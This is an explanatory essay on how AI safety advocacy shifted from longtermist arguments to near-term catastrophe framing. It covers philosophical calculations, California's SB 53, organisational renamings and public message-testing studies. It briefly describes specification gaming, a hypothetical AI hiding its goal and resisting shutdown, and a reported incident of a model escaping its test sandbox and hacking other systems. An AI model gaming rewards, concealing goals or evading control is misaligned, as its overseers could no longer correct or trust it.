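# How reframing AI risk around near-term catastrophe shifts research priorities

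## What do "longtermist" and "catastrophe-centred" mean, and what is a frame?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including ending humanity. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a machine far more intelligent than people would escape their control. Effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, then shaped much of the field. For years, advocates justified this work by appealing to the vast number of people who might live in the future. Since about 2022, many of them have given a plainer reason: AI could soon kill people who are alive today. Reframing means giving a new public reason for the same cause, whether or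 not the advocates' own reasons have changed.

Either reason can support the same work, such as alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers train a system by scoring its outputs, but a score is a poor substitute for what they intend. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* mentions a program that paused Tetris for ever to avoid losing. Another model learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level, but it kept heading right when researchers moved the coin. Mistakes like these do little harm in a game, but a much more capable system with the wrong goal could behave well in training, conceal the goal, and later resist people's attempts to switch it off.

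The longtermist case for funding this research rests on the people who will live if humanity survives. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. At about a century per life, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. If a research programme lowers the chance of losing them all by a millionth of one percentage point, the expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or a hundred million lives. If we count only the eight billion or so people alive now, the same reduction saves about 80 lives in expectation.

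Bostrom's calculation depends on a forecast and on the moral premise that a life has the same value whether the person already exists or is yet to be born. Longtermism is the broader view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that longtermists increasingly argue for this view by pointing to dangers that could prevent future generations from existing, and that many of them rank AI first among those dangers. Many people reject the premise about unborn lives. Shulman and Thornley add that it would justify too much, since a government that based policy on it would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minute reductions in risk.

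The catastrophe-centred case is that AI may soon kill or harm very many people now alive, and that this is reason enough, even without counting future people, to fund research that makes such a disaster less likely. Shulman and Thornley calculate that governments should do much more about catastrophes "even if future generations do not matter at all". They assume the present-lives view, on which only people alive now count, for the sake of the calculation, but one can also hold it as a matter of ethics. Philosophers class it as a person-affecting view, one of a family of theories on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody.

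The catastrophe-centred case depends heavily on AI timelines, the estimates of when AI will reach some very high level of ability. If dangerous AI arrived in 2125, almost everyone alive today would already be dead, so the present-lives argument would lose nearly all its force, though Bostrom's sum would barely change.

### Killing 99 per cent and killing everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a comparison in 1984 that separates the two arguments, and Bostrom quotes it in full. It has three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

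The same comparison works with an AI disaster in place of the war. If eight billion people are alive, a disaster that kills 99% of them kills 7.92 billion, and one that kills everyone kills 8 billion, so extinction is about 1% worse if only present lives count. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives also count, and the 80 million survivors of the 99% disaster would rebuild, then going from 99% to 100% loses more than a million times as many lives as going from peace to 99%.

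The comparison depends on whether survivors would rebuild. In a forum post titled *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Tom Barnes uses the same comparison but explicitly assumes that humanity recovers, and that assumption drew most of the criticism in the replies. One commenter thought effective altruists were far too confident that a collapsed civilization would ever settle other stars. Another argued that a population of a few thousand would stay exposed to new dangers for a very long time, while a third saw no reason why survivors would not recover. If survivors have only an even chance of recovering, the 99% disaster already forfeits half the expected future, so Parfit's two steps are about equally bad.

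Longtermists, then, want above all to avoid an existential catastrophe, which Shulman and Thornley, following the philosopher Toby Ord, define as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case. Bostrom lists three others: humanity never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irreparably bad form, or reaches it and then ruins its prospects. A permanent tyranny that rested on AI could qualify even if it killed nobody, whereas a disaster that kills billions does not qualify if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, which would be extremely horrible but, by this definition, endurable. Parts of the concept remain unsettled. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether to judge the loss by how things turn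 out or by what one could expect beforehand, and whether what is lost is potential or expected value.

Some projects make sense only if the far future counts, because they do little for people alive now but improve humanity's long-run prospects. Shulman and Thornley call them pure longtermist goods, and one example is a refuge from which survivors could rebuild civilization. A longtermist may also want a trajectory change, a lasting improvement in how good the future is, as distinct from whether there is one. In Barnes's example, preventing extinction might secure a future that realizes 1% of humanity's potential, and moving from there to full potential would be worth 99 times as much. The catastrophe-centred case does not directly support either kind of project.

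### How large is a catastrophe?

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, but the survivors may recover. Authors disagree about how large the share must be. Shulman and Thornley require at least 5 billion deaths. One forecast they draw on is about a 10% fall in world population within five years, which is about 800 million people today. Another is about engineered pandemics causing a billion deaths.

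American law uses the word for far smaller events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The governor approved it on September 29, 2025. The act, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

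Size alone is not enough under SB 53. The harm must come from a single incident in which an advanced model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

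The act excludes lawful activity by the federal government, as well as information the public could find elsewhere in much the same form. A cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property and hurts no one can meet the definition, but small harms that build up slowly across millions of conversations cannot, because there is no single incident. The statute includes loss of control, the central fear of AI safety since the field began, but its definition is based on deaths, injuries and dollars and does not depend on whether humanity would recover.

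Shulman and Thornley's threshold is about a hundred million times the number of casualties in SB 53. Two people can therefore agree that AI might cause a catastrophe while picturing very different events, and an estimate of one event's probability can't be used for the other. For example, Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of about 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century, and about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war.

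### Frames and their three tasks

People apply different arguments to a disaster depending partly on how the question is put. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave members of the public a version of Parfit's comparison in which the lesser disaster kills 80%. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one. Other participants saw the same death tolls but first read a short text about the long future that humanity could still have if anyone survived, and their figures were 50% and 39%.

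Sociologists who study protest movements call this kind of selection and emphasis framing. A frame is a way of presenting a problem that covers what is wrong, what people should do about it and why the listener should act. Erving Goffman introduced the term to sociology in 1974 for the mental schemes people use to make sense of events. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews how later researchers applied it to movements, whose members deliberately build frames, and argue over them, to win recruits and weaken opponents.

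Benford and Snow divide framing into three tasks. Diagnosis identifies the problem and who is to blame. In AI safety, a typical diagnosis is that competing companies are building systems whose goals they cannot reliably set. The second task, prognostic framing, proposes a remedy, which might be more alignment research and slower, better-tested releases. The third, motivation, is the call to join in, and it is where the longtermist and catastrophe-centred cases differ most. An advocate can keep the diagnosis and remedy word for word but appeal to listeners' concern for their own families instead of for 10¹⁶ future people.

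A change in diagnosis may also change the rest of the frame. Benford and Snow report some evidence that a movement's diagnosis narrows the range of remedies its members find reasonable. If the trouble with AI is that many people may die soon, a refuge for rebuilding civilization is no longer an obvious answer. Motives can also work against each other. In the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, activists who stressed the severity and urgency of the danger came to feel less able to do anything about it, and they compensated by appealing to duty. This is only one movement, but AI safety advocates who speak of death within a few years also stress severity and urgency.

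### Fitting a frame to an audience

A frame has to connect with what its audience already cares about. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, Snow, Rochford, Worden and colleagues (1986) assumed that people do not take part in a movement without this connection, and identified four ways of making it. They studied two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements.

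Bridging links two frames that have compatible outlooks but have had no organizational tie. *Mind the Gap!* proposes uniting AI safety with AI ethics research, which is an example of bridging if their outlooks are compatible. *Whose Safety?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they are, because it argues that the AI safety community has deep ties to eugenics.

Amplification strengthens a value that the audience already holds, as when a campaigner tells parents that AI may kill their children.

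Extension widens a frame to include further concerns that matter to possible recruits. Company safety rules offer a rough parallel. Most omit discrimination, according to *Whose Safety?*, but those of the chip-maker NVIDIA cover "unlawful discrimination at scale" and send such cases to an independent ethics committee. Extension is the risky one for a movement. Benford and Snow cite studies in which it caused disputes over ideological purity and turf. They also cite a study of the nineteenth-century American labour movement, in which ordinary supporters extended the frame further than the leaders liked. Extension can thus lead to agenda drift, a gradual change in what a movement works on that its founders did not choose.

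Transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which sees AI as a threat to human survival, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees it as a source of growth. The Distributed AI Research Institute rejects both views and presents AI as something people can reshape or refuse.

By these definitions, the longtermist case was an attempt at transformation, because most listeners had to adopt a new belief about the value of people who do not yet exist. The catastrophe-centred case is mostly amplification, since nearly everyone already wants to stay alive.

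### A new reason or a new belief?

When people change how they frame an issue, this is only weak evidence that their beliefs have changed. Sociologists distinguish a frame from an ideology, which is a broad and durable set of beliefs. In *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research*, Oliver and Johnston warn against inferring ideology from frames. Both sides of the American abortion dispute, for example, use the language of rights.

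The replies to Barnes's post show how hard it is to tell a change of wording from a change of belief from outside. Barnes had noticed effective altruist organizations talking less about longtermism and more about global catastrophic risk, and guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of the shift, which would mean the advocates' beliefs had not changed. A researcher at Giving What We Can, which advises donors, denied this. The organization had renamed one of its causes from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks" so that the name would suit donors with different moral starting points, and it would still recommend projects that only a longtermist could justify. Another respondent had come to favour the newer wording partly because AI now seemed likely to arrive sooner, which is a change of belief about timing rather than ethics. A third, who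 works on technical AI safety and is not a longtermist, was actually motivated by the danger to people now alive.

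## How did the case for AI safety move from the far future to the next few years?

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the fear of uncontrollable machines to a wide readership. For Bostrom, the stakes include people who do not yet exist and humanity's "cosmic endowment", the stars and galaxies that a surviving civilization could one day settle. But a reader can share the fear without holding any view about those future people.

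By early 2022 effective altruists had made the long-term future part of their brand. They had a Long-Term Future Fund and an FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Open Philanthropy, a foundation and one of the main funders of AI safety, had divided its work into "longtermism" and "Global Health and Wellbeing".

The promotion peaked in August 2022 with *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill. The book defends longtermism but sets aside the "strong" version, which holds that protecting future generations is *the* key moral priority rather than one of several. The launch brought a surge of media coverage. Some effective altruists thought the campaign excessive, and one later objected that MacAskill was a trustee of the charity doing much of the promoting. AI was already the movement's main practical worry, but AI takeover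 fills only a small part of the book that made its best-known public argument. Around the time of the launch, MacAskill wrote that he and most specialists in existential risk thought AI accounted for the large majority of the danger.

### The proposals to drop it

Some advocates were urged to stop leading with the far future even before the book came out. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, published in April 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, where "transformative" means changing the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Alexander wrote that, on those numbers, AI might kill anyone now under about 50, along with everyone they know. Yet outreach often began by asking people to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as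 highly as themselves. Alexander thought philosophers who really were longtermists should say so. With everyone else, he preferred to talk about existential risk, because people would then debate the question he thought mattered most, whether there is really a high chance that we all die soon.

Alexander also asked whether leaving out the long future would change what anyone does, and had to build an artificial case in which it would. In it, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people then alive, and poverty is a tenth as bad as death. For someone who counts only the present, each option is worth 100 million lives, but a longtermist much prefers to prevent the war. Alexander admitted that nobody can really lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty, and that this was a hack to make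 the two views disagree.

*Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* cut the pitch down further. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, thought it was enough to claim that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. With eight billion people alive, those thresholds correspond to 80 million and 8 million expected deaths. Nanda's own estimate for AI was 10 to 20%, but the argument requires only 1%. A listener can accept it and still think that AI will very probably turn out fine, much as people expect the failure rate of bridges and aeroplanes to be far below one in a thousand.

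Nanda thinks both claims are strange enough already, and that each further premise risks losing the listener. He is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, and does not really identify as a longtermist, but this made no important difference to what he worked on. He confined the proposal to introductory material, and conceded that a movement recruited on these two claims might fail to notice the next great problem.

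In July 2022 a pseudonymous 23-year-old man in Britain made the same point using his own risk of dying. He combined Cotra's timelines with another researcher's estimate of a 7.9% chance that advanced AI, once it exists, causes an existential catastrophe. He calculated a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within 30 years, compared with 5.3% from natural causes, so AI made up 41% of his total risk of dying in that period. No single natural cause accounts for more than about a quarter of ordinary deaths, so by this estimate AI was also his most likely cause of death over those 30 years.

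The 41% is less alarming than it sounds because it applies only if the author dies young, and his own figures put the chance of that at about 9%. A commenter pointed this out and also found that the calculation counted some futures in which the author would already have died of something else, though correcting this changed the result little. The author agreed that his figures gave nobody a selfish reason to work on AI safety, since one person's effort hardly alters the odds. He wanted to show vividly that AI endangers people alive now.

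The journalist Matthew Yglesias came to a similar view in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*. He imagined someone on a bed-net programme discovering a new malaria parasite that will probably wipe out humanity within a few decades. The urgent task is to convince people that the parasite exists, and they do not need to adopt the philosophy of charity that led to its discovery. Yglesias considered the corresponding claim about AI very controversial, but he saw the dispute as one about facts.

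MacAskill disagreed in a reply to Alexander. He doubted that anyone could tell which message would work better without testing them, and favoured trying both. His more serious objection was that preventing extinction is a means to a goal, and that it is safer to promote the goal itself. People who take up a cause for a secondary reason may follow that reason elsewhere. For example, someone who gives up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which does nothing for animals. MacAskill imagined that if AI progress slowed over the following decade, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives could drift away. He also imagined that people who cared only about the present could decide that AI's benefits to them outweighed the risk, and try to speed it up. AI progress has not slowed, so the first scenario remains untested.

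In *EA and Longtermism* (2023), Claire Zabel argued for this change. She led the team for building the longtermist community at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for much of the outreach. She wrote the piece as a memo for a July 2022 retreat and published it, lightly edited, on June 2, 2023. Most of her colleagues had come to existential risk through effective altruism, and she suspected they assumed others would do the same. She doubted that they would choose moral philosophy as the best way to recruit help if they were told about the danger with no memory of how they had first come to it. She proposed telling people instead that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group was being reckless with technology.

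Zabel thought this pitch would have been much weaker ten years earlier. Since then AI had visibly improved, more credible people had argued that it was dangerous, and respected institutions had handled Covid-19 worse than many expected. She wanted only a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years. As a point against the shift, she acknowledged that relatively few of the people working full-time on AI and biological risks had come in through existential risk alone, although by 2023 she thought this was less true than when she first wrote.

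### New names for old programmes

Several organizations changed their labels in 2023. On September 29, Open Philanthropy (2023) announced a large round of hiring for its teams on global catastrophic risks. It described the whole division on the job page as "formerly known as the Longtermism team". Zabel's team, previously called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), became Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

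In a question session for applicants that October (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues' *AMA*, 2023), Barnes asked why the name had changed. Cotra replied that people don't need to be longtermists to work on risks from AI or biology, and that the new name implied no particular change of strategy. Her colleague Luke Muehlhauser added that "global catastrophic risks" was the original name, and pointed to posts from 2015 and 2018. The foundation had used the longtermist label for only part of its history before returning to the older name in 2023.

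Giving What We Can renamed its page "Safeguarding the long-term future" to *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, explaining in a note that the new title better reflects the causes and organizations it now recommends. But the charity still tells donors on that page that these risks are largest in scale when one considers future generations, and it warns that anyone who gives future people less weight might be less interested in supporting the work.

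The Longtermism Fund opened in August 2022, the month MacAskill's book came out. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* presented it as a choice for donors, especially those newer to the longtermist community, who wanted grants they could understand without much background. It had been renamed the Emerging Challenges Fund by November 2023, when Michael Townsend assessed it for Giving What We Can in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (2023). In 2026, Longview Philanthropy, the advisory group that ran the fund, decided to close it so that it could concentrate on advising major donors. By then, more than 2,000 donors had contributed and the fund had granted over $3.5 million. Longview Philanthropy's closing notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, described the fund's purpose as work on "extreme risks from emerging technologies" and did not mention longtermism.

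Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025), published shortly before the foundation became Coefficient Giving, later also dropped "risks" from a title, renaming the programme on "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". The foundation said it wanted to correct the impression some people had that it opposed AI. It also wanted room to fund work on AI's benefits, though the vast majority of the work it supported was still aimed at preventing catastrophes.

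### Public relations, a wider coalition or shorter timelines?

The timing gives some support to Barnes's guess that the 2023 shift was mostly about public relations. FTX collapsed in November 2022, which badly embarrassed a movement that had celebrated Bankman-Fried as a donor. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger set up a small group of leaders, including MacAskill and Zabel, to discuss whether outreach should rely less on the language of effective altruism. *Update on cause area focus working group* lists the FTX collapse as one of three prompts for the wider discussion, along with rapid progress in AI and growing mainstream acceptance that AI is risky. Of the eight people who answered the group's survey, seven wanted to move outreach towards particular causes, and seven agreed it was best to avoid big media pushes for effective altruism for the time being.

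This is better evidence that people worried about the term "effective altruism" than about "longtermism", and even for the former, the members rated the damage from FTX at only 4.5 out of 10 on average. The proposals are also older than the scandal. Zabel made this point in reply to Barnes, and took her 2022 draft as evidence that her reasons were not mostly about public relations. The date shows that FTX did not inspire her memo, but people worried about image before FTX too. Alexander had written openly about branding in April 2022, and he thought the new pitch had the advantage of forestalling accusations of neglecting people who are suffering now.

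If the motive was public relations, the organizations were acting on very little evidence. In a comment on *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, which polls the public for effective altruist groups, said they knew of no study that had directly tested whether the newer wording is better received. Barnes also thought it somewhat deceptive to change the stated reason for supporting a cause when one's real reason hasn't changed.

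Giving What We Can wanted a name that suited donors with different moral views. Townsend, the researcher who explained this, finds longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people move away from it. Cotra gave much the same explanation for Open Philanthropy. The wider coalition was real, since Nanda and the technical safety researcher who replied to Barnes were both already doing this work without being longtermists, but two people do not show how large it is. An organization that wants more allies will also care how it looks, so this explanation partly overlaps with Barnes's. The two explanations differ on whether newcomers hear a reason that people in the field actually hold.

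Zabel herself gave more weight to shorter AI timelines. She told Barnes that they had moved her substantially towards "global catastrophic risk", because more of the people doing outreach now mainly wanted to talk about AI or other catastrophes. They had kept using longtermist terms partly out of habit. Forecasts had shortened. Slow Boring reported that Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050 when she published her forecast in 2020, and 2040 two years later. The shift towards AI has continued since, and in 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours changed its strategy to focus more on it.

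Open Philanthropy was already using the phrase "global catastrophic risks" in 2015, five years before Cotra's forecast, so shorter timelines can't be the whole reason for the name. They do explain why it became easier to appeal to the listener's own survival. For the 2022 posts, I think the evidence favours timelines and coalition-building over public relations, because the writers gave those reasons at the time and at least one of them clearly held the view he was recommending. The renamings are harder to judge because the scandal, the new allies and the faster forecasts had coincided by 2023, and most of the testimony about motives comes from the people who chose the names.

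### "It could kill you" and "global catastrophic risk"

Two framings replaced longtermism, and advocates often treat them as one. "It could kill you" appeals to the listener's personal stake, so it only applies if the disaster would come within their lifetime. "Global catastrophic risk" is about how many people die, whoever they are. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would count as a global catastrophe on some definitions, but an average person would have a 90% chance of surviving it.

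Alexander, Nanda and Zabel had all recommended talking about the listener's death. One angry commenter on *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* thought this very misleading if an advocate seriously considers only disasters that leave almost no survivors. The commenter would have welcomed a real shift towards global catastrophes, because longtermists had neglected the lesser ones. The criticism does not fit Nanda well, since he had written that the collapse of civilization seemed terrible enough to him and that he did not much care about the difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone.

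An advocate who uses Alexander's preferred term, "existential risk", keeps a longtermist concept while giving the listener a reason that is not longtermist. Open Philanthropy's community team also mixes the two vocabularies when it says it works on risks "which could endanger billions of people" and hopes to protect "the future of human civilization".

By November 2026, people could make the case for AI safety without appealing to the distant future or estimating how many would die. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems with human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported that month. The worry is that models are learning to game the scores used to train them. A longtermist could give the same warning. Alexander had addressed his 2022 version to people under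 about 50, but almost everyone now alive can expect to live another three years.

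## Does the new argument bring in more people, and different ones?

Rethink Priorities set out to test how the public responds to the old and new labels. In its funding proposal, *Testing responses to "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk" etc*, it argued that the debate rested on speculation and proposed asking people instead. Several small donors paid for part of the work and Open Philanthropy paid for the rest. By August 2024, the researchers had run a set of pilot studies.

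The clearest numbers come from a study in which about 1,200 British adults read the names and short descriptions of several causes and ideas and rated each from 1 ("dislike a great deal") to 7 ("like a great deal"). AI safety averaged 6.00 and global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95. Longtermism averaged 4.75, which is lower but still mildly positive, since the midpoint is 4.

A gap of 1.25 points matters more if nearly everyone answers 5 or 6 to everything than if answers are spread across the whole scale, so the researchers also estimated how often a person would rate one item above another. They expected about 78% of people to rate AI safety above longtermism, 61% to rate it above effective giving, which scored 5.65, and about 51% to rate it above global catastrophic risk reduction. On this evidence, Open Philanthropy's new name is about as attractive as naming AI directly.

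People disliked the idea of longtermism as well as the word. In another of the pilots, Rethink Priorities divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups, which saw only terms, only descriptions, or both. Most terms did better once people knew what they meant. Longtermism did poorly in all three groups, including the one that saw only its description, which called improving the future, "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", a key moral priority. People also picked it most often as their least favourite.

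The remaining pilot, of about 1,400 American adults, comes closest to testing how to describe AI safety itself. Half the respondents read about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and the other half read about preventing threats that could lead to human extinction. The researchers expected wording about extinction to be less popular, and it generally was across the causes they tested. But the drop in popularity varied a lot, and pandemic preparedness was about equally popular with and without a reference to the destruction of humanity.

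Rethink Priorities warned against reading too much into these pilots, which tested only a few wordings. Most respondents also rated several items side by side, which encourages comparisons that people would not make if they saw only one. But intuition is no more reliable, as the team's prediction markets on six of the results got four wrong. In later studies, messages with the phrase "doing good better", a longtime slogan of effective altruism, consistently did worse than messages without it.

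A more basic problem with using the 78% figure to judge the reframing is that it compares longtermism, a moral view, with AI safety, a kind of work. A proper test would describe the same AI safety project to two groups, give one the longtermist reason and the other the catastrophe-centred reason, and compare their support. None of the three pilots did this, and neither of the two descriptions of AI safety they used mentioned the far future. The pilots do show that an advocate who leads with longtermism starts with a less popular idea than one who leads with AI.

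The response may also depend on the audience. Effective altruists had cited earlier message tests by Rethink Priorities as evidence that educated members of the public responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. A sceptic pointed out that two of the three best messages were mainly about risk. In the newer pilots, longtermism did relatively better among younger respondents. Effective altruism has recruited heavily among students, so its organizers may have been talking to the people least put off by longtermism.

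### From liking to acting

A movement needs some of its sympathizers to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 American adults which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages drawn at random and picked the most and least compelling.

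This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high mark. A theme has an average score of zero if people chose it as best about as often as they chose it as worst. Jobs scored highest, and children also scored very well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk had the lowest average of the six. In the detailed results, existential risk was worst or second-worst for most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract puts it last in every group.

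The paper is a campaigning document as well as a study. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI, and another works for the agency Blue State. Before they present the test, they argue at length that warnings of extinction fail to move people. They say they were themselves "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", but they think most people respond differently.

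Their ranking is relative, so the bottom theme could still persuade many people if they saw it alone. The ranking also doesn't clearly count against the catastrophe-centred case, because Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk a "diffuse or long-term" threat, whereas the new argument is that disaster may be close. The theme of weapons of mass destruction, which also concerns catastrophe, did better than existential risk, particularly among the oldest respondents and people who had voted for Donald Trump.

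Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, examined a similar question in a British trial in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about one of eleven harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. The lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that campaigners could use immediately to turn "passive concern into active participation". *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, gives some of the scores. Environmental harms scored highest, at 100, while job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. Since the top score is exactly 100, the scale is probably relative, and 14 should not be read as 14% of people.

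Extinction came last in both tests, which is more convincing because their methods were so different. The results for jobs differed. Americans put jobs first when they judged what would move them, but in Britain reading about job losses had only a middling effect. This could be because the countries differ, but people may also be poor judges of what will make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues found a hint of this in their focus groups, where participants cared deeply about jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw a reason for political action.

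More than a quarter of the participants in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, so some were willing to do more than answer survey questions. Because this figure covers all participants, regardless of what they read, it doesn't show whether those who read about extinction signed less often.

Other studies have found a much wider gap between what people say they will do and what they do. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one of three petitions about automation and AI, but about 3% of the sample signed when the researchers gave them a link to the petition site.

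Battiston and colleagues also randomly assigned some respondents to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and the economy. The pessimistic one raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points. But overall, the statements made people less willing to sign a petition, with a drop of about 3 points after the optimistic and balanced ones. An argument can therefore increase support for regulation without increasing activism. None of the statements mentioned extinction, so the experiment is evidence about political messages on AI in general.

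The best evidence on this gap comes from experiments on a different subject. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to British adults about real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Across two studies with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

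The researchers then tested whether the approaches that changed minds most also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few conditions, the two effects may still be moderately related, since the first result is statistically compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.5. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures.

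Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation is that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already had. Persuading people is therefore a separate task from getting supporters to act. For AI safety, much of the persuading may already be done. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. If most of the public already agrees, a better argument may add few members. All eight strategies in the second petition study increased signatures, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, and they differed much less in this than in their effects on opinion. That suggests the harder task is getting people to spend seven minutes on the subject, which the study's participants were paid to do.

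### What makes a catastrophe believable?

Warnings about extinction may do badly because people dislike thinking about it, or because they do not believe it will happen. Trippenbach and colleagues stress the first explanation. They draw on terror management theory, a psychological theory of how people defend themselves against reminders of death, and argue that people are more likely to dismiss a warning when it says everyone will die. If they are right, the catastrophe-centred pitch could provoke more resistance than the longtermist one because it focuses on the listener's own death. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this effect for AI.

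Focus groups in the summer of 2026 point more towards disbelief. The research firm Engagious played messages to conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions with dials. In July, the script supported its warning of catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Between the rounds, news emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped its sealed test environment and hacked others, in an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face. For the August groups, the firm replaced the executives' statements with a plain account of the incident. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and many participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident,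 were horrified.

This was not a controlled experiment, because the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, including a passage admitting that AI risk sounded like science fiction. It also published no scores. The result is still plausible. If it is right, we can learn less from the earlier tests, because the Seismic test took place in October 2025 and the British trial in March 2026, before campaigners had this example to use. The groups also supported six specific safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

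The British trial also found that reading about AI in warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Readers can picture how people would die in a war, whereas the bare claim that AI could end humanity doesn't explain how the deaths would happen. An earlier paper, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, tested short stories written in 2023 and found that the most compelling one described a hypothetical future harm to an identifiable victim. So a harm can be compelling before it happens, as long as people can see whom it would hurt.

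There is also evidence against making the argument too personal. Zabel had proposed telling people that they and their loved ones might die. But *What's scaring people about AI?*, an October 2025 study of 16 worries about AI by Travis M., found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about its effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. In the British trial, anger and concern for other people predicted action, but fear did not. Zabel's mention of loved ones may therefore motivate people more than the mention of their own deaths. These are correlations, however, and people who are already angry may just be more likely to sign petitions.

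People can change their views a lot when they hear the argument for longer and in a friendlier setting. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% before a Harvard book event in March 2026 to 70% after it. But these people had chosen to attend, half of them already put the risk at 50% or higher, and there was no comparison group.

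### Gloom and letters to the future

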